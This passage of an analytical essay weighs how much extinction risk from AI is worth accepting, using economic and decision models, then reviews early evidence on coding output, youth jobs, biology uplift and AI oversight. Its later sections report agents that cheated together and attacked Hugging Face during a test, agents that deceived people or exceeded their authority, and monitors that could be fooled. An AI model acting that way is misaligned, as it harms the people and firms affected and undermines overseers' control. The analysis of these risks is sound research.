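| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life don't lose value in the model as people get more of them. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the two can be compared directly. By the same formulas, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26% at a risk aversion of 2, so nearly all of the 29% comes from medicine. If this is right, Amodei's hopes of curing disease are a much better argument for taking risks with AI than any forecast of economic growth.

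Giving the future more weight makes the difference even larger. With a risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains, because people are risking a future they now value more. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would benefit too.

The 91% depends on there being room for many more people. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction for this. But if Earth could support only the original population, births would have to halve, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. The utilitarian would then accept no risk of extinction for longer lives, though they would still be very good for the people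 who lived them.

Others have built on this work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also considers existential risk and economic growth together, using a range of scenarios. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the new version pausing is best in some cases.

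### What to spend on making AI safer

People can also pay to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this is justified in most of its scenarios, even when it gives no weight to future generations.

At the same $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP each year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

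The effectiveness of the spending is the weak point. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* praises the paper for tackling an important question despite the lack of data, but notes huge uncertainty about its inputs. Still, the spending doesn't have to work very well. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $900 per person, so at $10 million per life, a year's spending pays for itself if it lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.009 percentage points, or about one in 11,000. Somebody could probably find projects that good, though perhaps not enough to absorb $300 billion every year.

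This conclusion is more robust than any limit on acceptable risk, because people who would accept a 5% risk and people who would accept 25% both benefit if the risk falls to 2%.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further. He sets the limit at 97% by assuming that superintelligence would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The case for accepting a very high risk therefore depends on whether AI can stop ageing as well as cure particular diseases.

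The acceptable risk also depends on whether people value the thousandth year of life as much as the fiftieth. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He accounts for this with a risk aversion of 0.26, a figure from health economics research. If we treat both lifespans as certain, this makes 1,400 years about 14 times as valuable as 40, instead of 35 times, and the highest acceptable risk of death falls only to 93%. People with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a 93% chance of death for a 7% chance of living 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would do that, which suggests that preferences about ordinary lifespans are a poor guide to extreme choices.

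The 97% figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. In most of his paper, he instead examines how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. About 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting if they have 40 years left on average. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But about 80% of the people who die that year would have survived a launch, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points. The two effects nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months.

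| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety research makes fairly slow progress. If the research achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait for it, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the delays. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of 29 years instead of none.

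A constant rate of progress isn't realistic, and Bostrom expects research to speed up sharply once people can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and then 5%. If developers took five years to finish the system and the risk was 20% at the outset, the best pause would last about nine months. If they could skip those five years, they should, and then pause for longer, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

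That advice depends on safety research becoming much easier at the end, and on developers pausing when they said they would. A company that had just won a race would have strong reasons not to pause, and if it didn't, rushing would only have made the danger arrive sooner.

Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it. In the same five-year scenario, starting from complete ignorance, testing raises the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years. It lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%, so the best policy in this model still leaves about a one-in-six chance that the system kills everyone.

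The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of position "abhorrent" under present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. At that age he should have more to gain from an early launch than most people, so his objection isn't simply that the calculation ignores his interests. But describing Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI leaves out its qualifications, since Bostrom says explicitly that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

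### When future generations count

People alive today can gain a lot from a gamble on AI because they will die even if humanity survives. Humanity as a whole could last a very long time without AI, so it has much less reason to hurry.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching AI with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. As an illustration, suppose other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a successful launch removes that danger, and AI's risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, as before. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if it waits 29 years, by which time AI's risk is below 1%, whereas the best delay for people alive today was eight months.

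If other causes had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay would fall to about eight years. People who care about future generations therefore need to estimate the other dangers humanity faces, and those estimates are no better than the ones for AI.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But he warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A technique that lowers the risk from 60% to 30% could increase the overall risk if it persuades someone to launch who would otherwise have waited.

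There are reasons besides caring about future people to treat extinction as worse than many separate deaths. In Jones's models, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but he points out that many people disagree. They may care about their children's futures or not want the world to end. In reply to a critic, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and that concern for one's children favours waiting, but he added that concern for one's parents favours not waiting.

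### Never stake everything

In *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Scott Alexander gives a different reason for refusing the gamble. Aaronson had pointed out that campaigners against nuclear power felt certain they were saving the world, but made it rely more on fossil fuels. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and thinks excessive caution has also done great harm in housing and medical research, but he thinks AI is a different kind of bet.

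He imagines a gambler who can bet once a day at double or nothing and wins 75% of the time. If she stakes everything, she gains 50% on average with each bet. After five such bets, $1,000 becomes about $7,600 on average, but she has a 76% chance of being left with nothing.

The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing what fraction of her money a bettor should stake so that it grows fastest over many bets. If she stakes a fraction *f* on each bet, a win multiplies her money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. If she wins three quarters of the time, her money typically grows by a factor of (1 + *f*)^0.75 × (1 − *f*)^0.25 per bet. This factor is largest when *f* is one half.

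| Stake | Average change per bet | Typical change per bet in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +12.5% | +10.0% |
| 50% | +25.0% | +14.0% |
| 75% | +37.5% | +7.6% |
| 90% | +45.0% | −9.0% |
| 100% | +50.0% | −100% |

Alexander thinks most technologies are excellent bets that risk only a small part of civilisation. A few more accidents like Chernobyl would have been terrible, but people would have recovered and had plenty of cheap nuclear energy. Developing a technology that could kill everyone risks everything, which a gambler shouldn't do even with very good odds.

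Several of Alexander's readers objected, correctly, that the rule is only right for someone with logarithmic utility. A gambler who values every dollar equally should stake everything each time, however likely she is to end up with nothing. The rule also leads to the kind of absurdity that Nordhaus saw in the dismal theorem, because anyone who applied it strictly to civilisation would have to refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. Alexander doesn't apply it that strictly, since he would still have allowed the first vaccination.

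People in Jones's model also have logarithmic utility, yet they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. This is because Jones gives extinction a value of zero, whereas the Kelly rule treats losing everything as infinitely bad. So the rule doesn't show how bad extinction is, which is the main thing people need to know to decide whether to accept the gamble.

The other objection is that the rule concerns repeated bets. Staking half works well because the gambler can bet again, but a superintelligence is either launched or not. One reader replied that AI research is already a long series of small bets, and that people should increase their stakes as long as the results are good. This advice is sensible for systems whose failures people can survive, but not for the first system that could kill everyone.

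Alexander's warning is still useful if humanity will face more than one such gamble. If humanity accepts a 10% risk of extinction ten times, its chance of surviving all ten is only 35%. The acceptable risk should also shrink as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 2, the first tenfold rise in consumption justifies a risk of 13.0%, but the second justifies only 1.3%.

### Who may accept the risk for others?

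Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's ability to refuse. A launch of superintelligence would expose everyone to the same risk, including people who would never have agreed to it.

Even people with identical preferences would disagree about how much risk to accept. The table applies the earlier formula, with a risk aversion of 2, to people with different levels of consumption who would all become ten times richer.

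| Yearly consumption today | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| $80,000 | 6.5% |
| $40,000 | 13.0% |
| $20,000 | 26.5% |
| $10,000 | 54.5% |

Bostrom thinks old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving faster. This seriously challenges the assumption that caution protects the vulnerable. But his argument depends on the worst off sharing in the benefits. They might not if AI also took away their bargaining power, and they would face the same risk of death either way.

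The people who decide may also want different things from everyone else. Bostrom mentions that those who take part in a successful launch could gain disproportionate profits and glory. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, says he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this his "Faust parameter". Someone with no interest in those questions would face the same risk without wanting the answers.

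Requiring everyone's consent would rule out almost any technology. Governments already expose people to risks from roads and power stations without asking each of them. People mostly tolerate this because the risks are small, the benefits are widely shared and they can vote the government out. A 10% chance of extinction is not a small risk, and the benefits of AI may not be widely shared. If a single country made the decision, nearly everyone who bore the risk would have no vote on it. Americans, for example, are about 4% of the world's population.

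In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not base their catastrophe policy on the vast number of future people, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They favor ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they say already justifies spending much more to reduce catastrophic risk. Their argument also seems to count against reckless speed in developing AI. If a government may not demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for the sake of future people, it is hard to see why it may expose those citizens to a large chance of death for gains that many of them don't want.

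### What a delay would have to achieve

A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk enough to make up for the benefits people lose while waiting. For a launch that would carry a 10% risk now, the table shows how far the risk would have to fall to justify waiting, using three of the earlier ways of counting costs and benefits.

| What counts | A one-year delay is worth it if the risk falls below | A ten-year delay is worth it if the risk falls below |
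|---|---|---|
| Consumption: a tenfold rise for people with 40 years left, risk aversion 2 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Life expectancy: 1,400 years instead of 40, for people alive today | 7.8% | Not worth it even at 0% |

If AI mainly makes people richer, or if humanity's survival is what matters, even slight progress on safety justifies a long delay. Most of the possible gain will still be available in ten years, and that gain is small compared with the value of staying alive. But if AI can give people alive today more than a thousand extra years, a ten-year delay would do more harm than it could prevent, because over a fifth of them would die before it ended.

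The case for hurrying depends mostly on superintelligence bringing radical life extension, and on nothing else being able to bring it soon. Bostrom accepts that if less powerful AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, much longer delays could be best. This suggests that governments could reduce the harm from waiting by speeding up medical AI while holding back the most dangerous systems, if the two can be separated.

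All of this assumes that people can use a delay to make AI safer. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. It might come too early to be useful, drive research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. He is relatively favourable to a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead today is only a few months, which is shorter than most of the delays in his table. A longer pause would need rival companies or governments to agree, and an agreement with China would probably require inspectors to check that the largest data centres were idle.

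## What AI's first years can and cannot show

Every limit on acceptable risk depends on how much good AI will do and how dangerous it is. Researchers can now measure a few of AI's effects, because many people have used generative AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best measurements cover a few kinds of work over about four years.

### Much more code, a little more software

Programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) stud
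ied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Compared with no AI tools |
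|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figure for releases covers only the first two generations, since agents that work alone can't publish software by themselves. Developers might also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, while those who adopted agents that work alongside a programmer made 109% more, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the increase.

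The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so if AI's work became 10% cheaper relative to people's, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour of human effort. In their model, even unlimited free code would raise final output by only a limited amount as long as people did the later stages.

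Users have gained even less than the number of releases suggests. In four large app marketplaces, total use of newly launched apps did not rise, although most of the marketplaces had more new apps than before. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could bring larger benefits.

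These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's economic effects will arrive slowly, but they don't show that the effects will stay small. AI could take over reviewing and releasing software too. Output might then rise enormously and bring the benefits optimists expect, but people would lose one of their main chances to catch a dangerous mistake, which could make AI harder to control.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one of AI's best-documented successes in science and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years, so those laboratories share the credit. The number of shapes it can predict is a poor measure of its effect on health, since any resulting drug still has to get through trials.

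According to the Los Angeles Times, AI has helped answer mathematical problems open for decades and design new viruses. It's hard to say whether the viruses are a benefit or a harm, because a designed virus could either treat an infection or cause one.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, where November 2022 is 100).

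Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, which is some evidence that AI contributed.

But the study doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. The Harvard economist David Deming suspects remote work instead. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

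Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such harm in a US government survey of households. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

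Both studies could be right. A graduate who wants to be a programmer but ends up waiting tables lowers the number of young people working in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. She is still worse off, though less so than if she had no job. The survey also covers far fewer people than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

Evidence from Europe is similarly mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, report that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not differed significantly from that at other firms.

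For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced workers over the next two years, with a larger effect on beginners. In an experiment, their willingness to use AI instead of a new employee was about half a point lower on a five-point scale if the work required judgement.

Beginners usually learn by doing simple tasks. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop the experienced workers they still want if AI does those tasks. A shortage of experts in twenty years could do much more harm than today's shortage of entry-level jobs, and it would leave fewer people able to check AI's work.

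### Novices in a laboratory and agents in a test

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

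So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and usually got further through each one. An analysis that Hong and colleagues hadn't planned in advance estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

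This is reassuring evidence about mid-2025 models, especially because the trial used them without their usual safety filters. It is much weaker evidence about the stronger models released since. The result should also make optimists a little more cautious, because an AI that can't help a novice with difficult laboratory work probably can't yet help a novice make medicines either. Trained scientists may get more out of it.

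Concern about AI agents rests on actual incidents as well as experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents involved in an attack on the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July 2026 had worked together for days to cheat. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

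The number of incidents has risen sharply in 2026, but so has the use of agents. If companies run ten times as many agents and see five times as many incidents, the average agent has become safer, even though the public faces more danger. Researchers can't tell how much of the rise in incidents comes from greater use unless companies also publish how much their agents are doing.

Before the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The cheating supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce behaviour developers don't want. The lack of any known egregious attempt to gain power counts against them only slightly, because today's agents may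 have had little chance of keeping any power they gained.

### How much should good news change the odds?

Under Bayes' rule, how far an observation should change a probability depends on how much more likely the observation is if one possibility is true than if the other is. Suppose we start with a 10% risk that AI ends in catastrophe, and then observe that AI is helping people in everyday life. We think this was 90% likely if the future will be good and 80% likely if it will end in catastrophe.

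Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible worlds end in catastrophe, and that 80 of those have everyday benefits first. The other 900 have a good future, and 810 of them have the benefits. We now know that we are in one of the 890 worlds with benefits, and 80 of those end in catastrophe, so the risk is 80/890, or about 9%.

Bringing the risk below 1% would take 21 independent observations of this strength. Better chatbots, faster programming and cheaper translation aren't independent, because they all result from AI models becoming more capable. Someone who counts each as a separate reason for optimism is mostly counting the same evidence again.

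Almost every view of AI predicts everyday benefits, so seeing them does little to show which view is right. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies will build dangerous systems partly because weaker ones are so useful. MacAskill expects most futures in which humanity survives to be pleasant by today's standards but far below what humanity could achieve. Everyday harms don't help much in choosing between the views either. Cowen expects many people to lose out on the way to a good future, so fewer jobs for young programmers are consistent with his forecast.

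The table compares everyday benefits with two other observations. All the probabilities are invented, and the starting risk is again 10%.

| Observation | How likely if the future is good | How likely if it ends in catastrophe | Risk if we observe it | Risk if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings everyday benefits | 90% | 80% | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Monitoring still catches nearly all serious misconduct by much stronger models | 60% | 15% | 2.7% | 19.1% |
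| Developers give up their lead when a safety test fails | 50% | 10% | 2.2% | 16.7% |

If AI had brought no everyday benefits, that would have been fairly strong evidence against a good future, but it has already brought some. The results in the other two rows still depend on what happens next, and either would change the risk considerably.

### Does control keep pace?

METR's findings about monitoring were fairly encouraging. The most advanced models worked through hard tasks in ordinary language, so people could often read their reasoning and spot a harmful plan. Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour. But these systems varied in quality, and METR thought it was possible to disable or fool them.

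Undetected harm can grow even if monitors keep catching the same share of harmful actions. Monitors that catch 95% of them miss 50 when models attempt 1,000 and 500 when models attempt 10,000. The missed actions may also do more damage if the models are more capable. A fall in undetected harm as models improve would be a better sign, and researchers could estimate that harm by planting examples of misconduct and recording how many the monitors miss.

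Tests are a weaker guide, because models may detect when they are being tested. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. This work could be more informative than another year of good test scores.

### Do wages hold?

The share of income that goes to wages could help show whether optimists or people who expect gradual disempowerment are right. If AI did most of the work that people do now and wages still made up about 55% of American output, the argument that workers will lose their income and bargaining power would look much weaker.

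A steady labour share of national income today shows very little, because hardly anyone expected wages to collapse while AI still needed so much human help. The share is also hard to measure. Historians have had nearly two centuries to study Britain's labour share between 1800 and 1840, yet Allen and Crafts disagree about whether it rose or fell. And the share could stay the same even if a few AI engineers earned vast salaries while everyone else's pay fell.

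It would be more useful to follow the pay of typical workers in occupations where AI can already do most tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have so far adjusted the number of jobs rather than base pay, which protects people who already have a job but doesn't help those who can't get one.

### Forecasts with a deadline

People who think nobody can foresee AI's effects are also predicting that confident forecasts will keep failing. Some forecasts will soon allow a test of that prediction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the Delphi study, whose experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 in each of 18 areas of risk. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts put the chance above 10% in five of these areas, including cyberattacks and unemployment.

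If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of reaching late 2030 without any catastrophe would be only 15%. They surely aren't independent, since one cyberattack could count in several areas. At the other extreme, if a single event accounted for all of them and had a 21.5% chance, the highest estimate reported for the five most severe risks, the chance of avoiding it would be about 79%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be somewhere between slight and strong evidence against the experts' forecasts. It would be little evidence about AI's long-run effect, though, because the study counts disasters that humanity could easily survive.

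### What the 2026 pauses show

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to monitor its agents more closely and paused training a powerful version. The hopeful reading is that developers will slow down when something goes wrong. OpenAI accepted a delay in a race where every month matters, and its staff now know how to pause again. Such willingness to slow down would make Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause more realistic.

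The pessimistic reading is that OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company, and only temporarily. Customers, investors and politicians were watching, so a pause might have been good for business even if nobody at OpenAI cared about the long-run danger. The pause also doesn't show what the company would do if stopping meant letting a rival overtake it.

Bayes' rule can make this disagreement more precise. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that a leading developer would stop for a serious danger even if it lost its lead. That kind of developer might be 90% likely to pause briefly after a public scandal, and the other kind 60% likely. Seeing a brief pause should then raise our estimate from 30% to about 39%. Suppose instead that we saw the developer give up its lead, and that this was 50% likely for the first kind and 5% likely for the second. Our estimate should then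 rise from 30% to about 81%.

Employees' behaviour is equally open to interpretation. In July 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, signed an open letter urging the American government to coordinate a global slowdown. Their public support makes an agreement to slow down more plausible. But they may have asked the government to act because they didn't expect their own companies to slow down alone.

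Governments have done more to inspect AI than to slow it. California passed one law setting up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another creating a register of AI auditors. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. A senator can easily introduce a bill, so this one is weak evidence of what the country will do. Inspections could matter more if they give governments a clear failure to act on. Better evidence will come the first time an independent assessor finds a profitable system unsafe and a government has to decide whether to stop it.
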